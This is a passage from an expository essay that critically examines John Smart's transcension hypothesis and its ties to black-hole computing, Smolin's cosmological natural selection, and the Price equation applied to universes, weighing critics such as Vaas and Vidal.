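A one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. But a black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, one of about 300 million tonnes would last 100 billion years, long enough for the mergers that Smart predicts.

Errors are harder to deal with, because any computer has to correct its mistakes and each correction produces entropy that it must store or expel. The number of operations a black hole performs over its lifetime grows as *M*⁴, where *M* is its mass, but its storage grows only as *M*². To avoid running out of storage, it must keep its error rate below roughly (*m*ₚ/*M*)², where *m*ₚ is the Planck mass, about 0.02 milligrams. A one-kilogram hole could make no more than about one error in 10¹⁵ operations, and a hole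 that lasted 100 billion years no more than about one in 10³⁸. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that error correction looks physically intractable even for very small black holes. They also find it hard to imagine how anyone could program a black hole, or decode the answer from the radiation it emits, because black holes scramble information so thoroughly.

Lloyd wrote in 2000 that a black-hole computer might be impossible to build, and that no known technology could compress matter that much. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives a lower maximum speed than Lloyd's, about 10⁴⁷ operations per second, for both a one-kilogram black hole and the litre-sized computer.

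Smart's account also conflicts with Lloyd's. Lloyd's computer delivers its answer through the radiation that escapes as the black hole evaporates, but Smart says that not even information can leak back out. If so, nobody outside could ever read the result of the computation. But if the radiation does carry the information out, it is hard to see how the same information could also pass into a daughter universe, which is Susskind's objection to Smolin's theory.

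### Watching the future from a black hole

Another reason Smart gives for a civilisation to move into a black hole is that it would eventually find little new in the universe outside. He cites an estimate by the astronomer Martin Harwit that implies astronomers could have found nearly every kind of object in the sky by about 2200. Smart argues that an advanced civilisation would then want to collect the remaining useful information as quickly as possible, and that it could do so at a black hole, where the rest of cosmic history would pass in almost no local time.

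Part of this is correct. Suppose an observer hovers at a distance *r* from the centre of a non-rotating black hole whose horizon has radius *r*ₛ. While the observer's clock advances by *t*, a distant clock advances by

*t* / √(1 − *r*ₛ/*r*).

At 1.0001 times the horizon radius, the square root is about 0.01, so about 100 years pass outside for each local year. The effect grows without limit closer to the horizon.

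Hovering at 1.0001 horizon radii from the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has about four million times the Sun's mass, would take an acceleration nearly 40 million times that of gravity on Earth. Each particle of incoming light would arrive with 100 times its original energy. The observer would also gain no computing time, because its computers would complete only one year of work per century outside. A civilisation that wanted to skip ahead could get the same result by switching its computers off for 99 years of every century.

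Smart goes further and says that, seen from inside the black hole, outside clocks run arbitrarily fast. This is wrong for a non-rotating black hole. A distant observer sees a falling clock slow down and fade at the horizon, because its light takes ever longer to escape. The falling observer does not see the reverse, with the outside world speeding up. They cross the horizon after a finite time on their own clock, and although light from outside keeps arriving, only light that set out early enough can catch up with them before they reach the singularity.

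Someone who falls into a black hole from rest at a great distance would see distant clocks behind them running at half speed as they crossed the horizon. In the Milky Way's central black hole, they would then have at most about a minute before reaching the singularity, so they would see very little of the universe's future.

The equations for an ideal rotating black hole include a second, inner horizon, where an observer would see the entire future of the outside universe in an instant. Physicists expect the energy of the incoming light to destroy this horizon, and the observer would be unlikely to survive.

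### Merger and reproduction

Smart expects the black-hole civilisations in each isolated group of galaxies to merge, rather than each make a universe alone. Our galaxy belongs to the Local Group, together with the Andromeda galaxy and dozens of smaller ones. Smart cites astronomers who predict that this group will collapse into a single galaxy in 50 to 100 billion years, while the accelerating expansion of space carries everything else out of view.

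To estimate how many civilisations would merge, Smart uses Frank Drake and Carl Sagan's range of one to a million technical civilisations in the Milky Way, assumes the same range for Andromeda and ignores the dwarf galaxies. That gives between two and two million, and he intuitively favours the high end. The total could be larger, because estimates like Drake's usually count the civilisations detectable at one time, while the merger would include all that had ever formed.

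Each civilisation would bring its own incomplete picture of reality. Smart proposes that the civilisations would compare these pictures, compete and cooperate, and that the resulting selection would make the next universe more robust and complex. He likens this to the monthly competition among eggs in a human ovary.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The Local Group becomes one galaxy | Gravity and models of cosmic expansion |
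| Black holes merge | General relativity and detections of gravitational waves |
| Intelligence enters a black hole intact | Speculation about machinery smaller than atoms |
| Merged intelligences compare what they know | No physical model |
| Selection picks the best | Analogy with eggs |
| The result becomes a new universe | Smolin's untested bounce |

Civilisations would not necessarily merge when their galaxies do. Stars almost never collide when galaxies merge, and a black hole with the mass of a planet is a far smaller target than a star. Smart also considers a version in which civilisations travel to the giant black hole at the centre of their galaxy. This would at least bring them together, and ordinary objects could cross the horizon of a black hole that large without being torn apart. He thinks this version is less likely, because he expects advanced intelligences to care more about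 their own internal time than about time outside.

Smart hopes that an intelligence could survive entering a smaller black hole, but this depends on machinery smaller than an atom. He points out that the size of an atom is 25 orders of magnitude above the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect quantum gravity to become important. But this range of sizes is no evidence that anything can be built within it, and nobody knows of parts smaller than a proton that could be assembled into a machine.

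The claim that the merger takes almost no internal time has the same fault as the claim about outside clocks. Anyone inside a black hole reaches the singularity long before a merger billions of years later could affect them. An intelligence that stayed outside the horizon could wait, but it would not yet be where new universes form in Smolin's theory. Merging also turns many possible parents into one, which affects the number of daughter universes.

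### Civilisations that fall silent

Smart calls the departure of intelligence from the visible universe "transcension". It would help explain the Fermi paradox: why we see no sign of other civilisations if they are common. He predicts that astronomers will find "radio fossils", civilisations that leak radio signals briefly and stop soon after their machines surpass them. In *The transcension hypothesis*, his 2012 paper in *Acta Astronautica*, he says these signals should cease "without exception".

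The paper also predicts that planets with signs of life should be rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, because older civilisations should lie there. Astronomers could look for a planet that had become a black hole, which would still pull on its star but would no longer block any noticeable light.

Smart also has to explain why no civilisation sends a deliberate message before leaving. He argues that a one-way message makes its receivers more alike, which reduces the variety available for merger and selection, and that every advanced civilisation will come to consider this unethical. But receivers might use a message to develop in new directions, and he does not prove that messages would always reduce variety overall.

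The obvious objection to Smart's hypothesis is that it requires every civilisation to behave in the same way. A civilisation could build very dense computers at home and still send probes to other stars. At one percent of the speed of light, a probe could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If there were a million civilisations and one in a thousand chose to expand, any one of those thousand could fill the galaxy with visible activity.

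Smart replies that civilisations that stay in ordinary space are developmental failures, and that such failures are rare late in an organism's life cycle. He allows for brief broadcasts and some engineering by young civilisations in small parts of a few galaxies. But a civilisation that has just acquired powerful technology is presumably at an early stage, and in a reply to a reader of his essay *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) says that an embryo's survival is very questionable early in its development. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, questions an assumption that Smart shares with most people searching for extraterrestrial intelligence, that advanced intelligence must pass through a technological civilisation. Vinn suggests that a sufficiently capable mind might not need one.

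By 2026, no search had confirmed a signal from another civilisation. This is consistent with transcension, but equally with civilisations being rare, short-lived or too faint to detect. Smart's prediction is also hard to test because it implies that civilisations are detectable only briefly. Suppose a million civilisations arose in the Milky Way over the past 10 billion years and each leaked radio signals for 200 years. On average, only 0.02 of them would be transmitting at any moment, so we would probably hear nothing. To see a civilisation fall silent, astronomers would have to find one and keep watching it. The test with planets needs a large sample of worlds with confirmed signs of life, which astronomers do not yet have. A long-lived civilisation that had clearly surpassed its biological makers and was still broadcasting would refute Smart's strict version.

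### Smart's expectations for AI

Smart also applies his model to AI. He says that human-level AI can only emerge from a large population of varied, competing systems, never from a single engineering project. He expects its ethics to grow with its complexity, and the population to police its worst members. In 2021 he added that there is little science to prove or disprove such beliefs. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, he predicted that a conversational interface, built statistically from the bottom up, would arrive within about a decade, long before more advanced AI. Today's chatbots fit much of that description, but single companies train the leading ones in large engineering projects, which counts against his claim that AI has to grow out of a worldwide population of simple assistants. His main evidence that ethics will grow is the argument by Steven Pinker and others that people have become less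 violent over history. Critics dispute that argument, and even if it is right, machines may not follow the same course as humans, who evolved to live in groups. Today's chatbots also depend on people to build and maintain them, whereas Smart was writing about autonomous machines that improve and reproduce themselves.

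## Whether selection could favour universes with intelligent life

Constants that suit life may leave a universe with fewer ordinary black holes. Selection favours such constants only if intelligent life adds more daughter universes than the missing black holes would have produced. Biologists have a standard equation for such comparisons, and two researchers at Oxford have applied it to universes.

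### CNS and the Price equation

The researchers are the zoologist Andy Gardner, who is not the James Gardner of the selfish biocosm, and the physicist Joseph Conlon. Gardner and Conlon (2013), in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe*, restate Smolin's theory using an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe selection of any kind. It tracks the average value of some character, which here could be the mass of a particle:

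Δ*c̄* = cov(*b*ᵢ/*b̄*, *c*ᵢ) + E[(*b*ᵢ/*b̄*) Δ*c*ᵢ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ*c̄* | change in the character's average value from one generation to the next |
| *b*ᵢ | number of black holes, and so of daughters, in universe *i* |
| *b̄* | average number of black holes per universe |
| *c*ᵢ | value of the character in universe *i* |
| Δ*c*ᵢ | average difference between universe *i*'s daughters and universe *i* itself |
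| cov, E | covariance and average, taken over all universes in the generation |

The covariance measures selection. It is positive when universes with a high value of the character tend to make more black holes than average. The other term measures imperfect inheritance and is zero if daughters copy their parents exactly.

If one universe makes 100 black holes and another makes 10, the average is 55 and the relative numbers are 1.82 and 0.18. With *c* set to 1 for the first universe and 0 for the second, the covariance between *c* and the relative number is 0.41. If copying is exact, the first type's share therefore rises from 50 to 91 percent in one generation. A direct count of the daughter universes gives the same result.

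Gardner and Conlon then asked what universes would appear designed to do. They treated each universe as if it chose its traits to make as many black holes as possible, and proved six links between this imaginary choice and the effects of selection. For example, if every universe already has the best possible traits, selection changes nothing and no mutant can do better. If all universes fall equally short of the best, selection has no differences to act on, but it would favour a better mutant as soon as one appeared. They concluded that successive generations of universes would look increasingly designed to make black holes. They do not claim that this process has shaped any universe.

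Some critics had called CNS only loosely Darwinian because universes neither die nor compete for resources. The proof settles this dispute, since neither death nor competition appears in the Price equation and selection therefore does not require them.

Gardner and Conlon assume that each black hole produces exactly one daughter universe, but they give physical reasons to doubt that black holes produce any. A black hole has finite entropy and so a finite number of internal states, which seems too few to include a whole universe. They would also expect a new universe to have different forces and particles, not just slightly different constants. Relativity also provides no common clock for separate universes, so it is unclear what a "generation" of them means physically.

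Gardner and Conlon describe life as a by-product, but they take this from Smolin rather than deriving it. Their equation counts black holes regardless of what made them. If Crane is right that civilisations build black holes, intelligence is another way to produce daughter universes, alongside stars, and whether selection favours it depends on how many black holes civilisations and stars each produce.

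### Michael Price's argument from complexity

Michael Price, who heads the Centre for Culture and Evolution at Brunel University London, argues without counting daughter universes that intelligent life is more likely than black holes to be an adaptation for reproducing the universe. Price (2017), in *Entropy and Selection*, notes that biologists consider a trait more likely to be a product of selection the more complex and improbable its order is. If the same holds for selection among universes, the most improbably ordered thing in a universe is the most likely adaptation for reproducing it. Price favours intelligent life because living things have the most improbable order of anything known. In Brunel University London's *Is life more likely than black holes to be an adaptation*, he allows that both are plausible candidates.

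Improbable order is good evidence of selection, but it does not show what was selected or for what purpose. Biological evolution already explains why organisms are complex. A flea on a dog is far more intricate than the dog's hair, but its complexity helps fleas reproduce, not dogs. The most complex parts of an organism also need not be the ones that reproduce it, since a sperm cell is much simpler than a brain. To show that a trait is for reproduction, biologists have to show that it leads to more offspring, and Price would have to show that life leads universes to have more offspring.

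He could answer that evolution on Earth does not explain the physical constants that made it possible. In ProSocial World's *Could Cosmological Natural Selection Assign a Function to Life?* (2016), he suggests that life and the conditions that permit it might together be a "higher-order adaptation". This argument is better because the flea objection does not apply to it. But it is also the usual fine-tuning argument, and observer selection also explains why we observe constants that permit life.

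Price also says in that essay that in every version of CNS-I, intelligence creates new habitats for itself and must give them the physical laws of its home universe to live there. That would explain how daughter universes inherit their constants. But it does not describe Crane's civilisations, which make black holes for energy, or Smart's, whose minds do not survive into the next universe. Price adds that scientists cannot currently test CNS-I conclusively.

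### Counting the daughters

Whether intelligent life could produce enough daughter universes to affect selection is partly a question of arithmetic. The estimate below uses Smart's figures but is not his own.

Suppose that one universe is lifeless and makes 100 stellar black holes, while another has constants that suit life and makes only 90. The second leaves more daughter universes only if its civilisations make more than 10 additional black holes. Such a trade-off is plausible. In a letter that Smolin answered in 2014, Jeffery Winkler pointed out that it is easy to imagine a universe better than ours at making black holes and worse at producing life.

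Sicilia, Lapi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black Hole Mass Function Across Cosmic Times I*, combined a computer model of how single and paired stars evolve with data on star formation in galaxies. They estimated that stellar black holes contain up to about 1 percent of ordinary matter. The observable universe has about 4 × 10¹⁹ stellar black holes, according to *There are 40 billion billions of Black Holes in the Universe*, an announcement from SISSA, the Italian institute where several of them work. That is far more than the roughly 100 billion black holes in Price's essay or the hundreds of trillions in Smart's NASA chapter. Such low figures make the contribution of civilisations look much more important than it would be.

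Smart expects civilisations to merge within each group of galaxies, so the Local Group is the natural place to compare the number of stellar-mass black holes with the number of civilisations. Bambi (2025), in *Stellar-Mass Black Holes*, estimates that the Milky Way contains 100 million to 1 billion of these black holes. If Andromeda has as many, together they have 200 million to 2 billion. Smart estimates that the same two galaxies contain between two and two million civilisations.

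| Civilisations in the Local Group | Daughters added | Compared with stellar black holes |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, merged into one parent | 1 | 1 in 200 million to 1 in 2 billion |
| Two, reproducing separately | 2 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |
| Two million, reproducing separately | 2 million | 0.1 to 1 percent |

If the civilisations merge into one parent, selection favours intelligence only if constants that suit life reduce the universe's number of stellar black holes by less than one in 200 million. Even with two million separate parents, the reduction has to stay below about 1 percent.

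As Crane argued, a tiny advantage could still prevail over enough generations, provided that suiting life did not otherwise reduce the number of daughters a universe produced. But daughters would have to inherit the right constants very accurately. With one merged parent per group, if more than about one in 200 million daughters of a life-bearing universe were lifeless, the losses would outweigh the gain, unless lifeless universes gave rise to life-bearing ones often enough to replace them. The second term in the Price equation describes this effect.

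Crane's version does much better. The million-tonne black hole he suggests contains about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a quarter of a second. At perfect efficiency, a civilisation that captured all the Sun's light could make a billion of them in less than eight years. One such civilisation in each galaxy would produce at least as many new universes as the stars do, if small artificial black holes produce universes in the same way as large natural ones.

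Nobody knows whether selection favours universes with intelligent life. Physics World's *Holes in a final theory*, a review of Smolin's ideas, asks how many universes each collapse produces, and what would happen if a whole universe recollapsed and all its black holes merged. If a daughter universe forms as soon as a black hole does, each civilisation in Smart's hypothesis will have reproduced long before the merger, so the merger could not improve the result.

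In *Evo Devo Universe?*, Smart considers a universe whose final collapse would let all its civilisations merge. He thinks evolution would avoid this, because a branching family of universes is more robust than one that relies on a single line of descent. The same reasoning counts against merging two million civilisations into a single parent.

If a universe suited to life formed 10 percent fewer stellar black holes, the single daughter universe produced by its merged intelligence would have to leave as many descendants as 20 million to 200 million ordinary daughters to make up for the loss. Smart could reply that this daughter would be better than ordinary ones, but he can hardly claim so large an improvement, because he says that intelligence can change a universe only slightly in each cycle.

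### Rare universes like ours

Smart could also reply that complex universes do not need to be common, since he already expects simple ones to outnumber them, as bacteria outnumber people.

The comparison with bacteria leaves out competition and limited resources. Bacteria stop multiplying when their food runs out, and humans can live on things that bacteria have not used up. Universes in Smolin's theory have no such limits, so a lineage that reproduces more slowly keeps shrinking as a share of the total. The exception is if simple universes keep producing complex ones by mutation, but then mutation maintains the complex universes while selection works against them.

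The reply also removes the main attraction of CNS. Smolin wanted a theory in which a typical universe looks like ours, so that natural selection alone would explain what we see. If universes like ours are rare, we need some other reason for finding ourselves in one. The obvious reason is that simple universes contain nobody to observe them, but this is observer selection, the explanation Smolin was trying to replace.

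Selection would still have some effect in a mixed theory of this kind. Among universes with observers, those whose civilisations make more daughter universes would become more common, as long as they made as many stellar black holes as the others. An observer would then expect to live in a universe where intelligence arises easily. Evidence that intelligence is common would therefore count slightly in Smart's favour, though other explanations would predict it too.

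### The makers of the first universe

If intelligent beings made our universe, we still need to explain where they came from. Rüdiger Vaas has raised this objection to cosmological artificial selection, Clément Vidal's proposal that intelligent beings deliberately select or create the next universes. In *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything*, Vaas (2009) asks whether the proposal is a convincing explanation. He gave his objections more briefly in a commentary published by Vidal (2009) in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*.

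In the commentary, Vaas argues that the makers must have evolved in a universe that already suited life. Unless the chain of makers goes back forever, at least one such universe arose without a maker, through chance, natural selection or some deeper law. Whatever explains that universe might explain ours as well, so the proposal only moves the problem of fine-tuning to an earlier universe. Vaas also objects that the proposal explains something complex by something more complex, and that it appeals to the makers' intentions without saying what they were. According to Vidal, John Byl made the same complaint about complexity in 1996, against Harrison's theory.

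Vaas does not consider these objections decisive. He notes that the makers would be part of nature, so the proposal involves nothing supernatural. And if humans learned to make universes, that would be some evidence that our own universe had makers, because it would be a remarkable coincidence for ours to be the first universe in which anyone had done so.

Vidal replies that every explanation of fine-tuning leaves something unexplained, since one can also ask where a multiverse or a fundamental law came from. This is fair, but Vaas objects more specifically that the makers need a life-friendly universe, which is what they are supposed to explain. Vidal answers by proposing an endless cycle with no first universe. To avoid moving the problem back, he also supposes that the fine-tuning does not improve from one cycle to the next, which he admits is at odds with what we know of cosmic evolution.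 But if universes never improve, selection does not explain why their constants suit life so well.

Vidal also defends his proposal by pointing to its scope. He concedes that Smolin's theory is "much better" if fine-tuning is the only question, but says his own also addresses what intelligence is for and how it could outlast a dying universe. This scope makes the proposal interesting but is not evidence that it is true. In *The Beginning and the End*, he warns that "design" is an answer that always works and therefore explains nothing. The same objection applies to his proposal unless he can say which constants the makers would choose and which they would avoid.

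These objections apply less to Smart than to Harrison or Vidal. His lineage of universes starts with simple ones and improves gradually, and he expects earlier intelligences to have been simpler than their successors, so he does not explain something complex by something more complex. But the first universe with intelligent life must still have arisen without help from intelligence. Chance or selection for ordinary black holes would have had to produce most of the fine-tuning before Smart's mechanism could begin, so intelligence could explain only later refinements.

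### The reception of versions with intelligence

Smolin has said little about these ideas in print. Paul Sorensen suggested in his 2014 letter that intelligent beings would have reasons to make black holes, and that selection would then favour universes whose laws such beings can understand. Smolin called the idea elegant but thought such speculation should wait until physicists had confirmed the predictions of CNS, answered the objections to it and ruled out its rivals. Heavy neutron stars now count against its clearest prediction, so those conditions may never be met.

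Sorensen's suggestion points to a possible difference from observer selection, because an observer has to survive but does not have to understand physics well enough to build a black hole. Smart similarly suggests that simple laws such as *E* = *mc*² may be common because they help intelligence to develop. It is hard to measure how comprehensible a universe is, however, because physicists have no other universe to compare with ours and know only the laws they have managed to discover.

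Ćirković and Dimitrijević (2018), in *Putting the Cart Before the Horse*, are more receptive to the idea. They treat the co-evolution of universes and observers as a fourth answer to fine-tuning, besides design, a multiverse and the view that the constants have no explanation. They offer two preliminary models, which they place "on the level of speculative metaphysics", and hope that large computer simulations will eventually yield testable predictions.

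Hardly any of this discussion concerns Smart's own mechanism. Smolin's reply names Crane and Harrison, and Gardner and Conlon cite none of the four CNS-I authors. Vaas's 2009 commentary on Vidal's proposal does not mention Smart, although a 2019 chapter by Vaas cites him. The abstract by Ćirković and Dimitrijević traces their idea to the ancient Stoics and does not name Smart.

The writers who engage most with Smart's work are his associates. Vidal, who cites Smart in the reply to Vaas, founded the Evo Devo Universe research community with him in 2008. Price (2017) says that his work on CNS-I led him to that community, and he and Smart helped edit the 2019 volume containing Vaas's chapter. The group has published its critics as well as its supporters, but Smart's claim that civilisations become black holes, merge and then reproduce has received little scrutiny from outside the group.

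In his chapter, Smart calls the evo devo universe hypothesis "a self-selected and suspicious fantasy" that readers should treat warily until someone can evaluate it more objectively, and he introduces the developmental singularity as "even more speculative". He is much less guarded in his 2012 paper on transcension.
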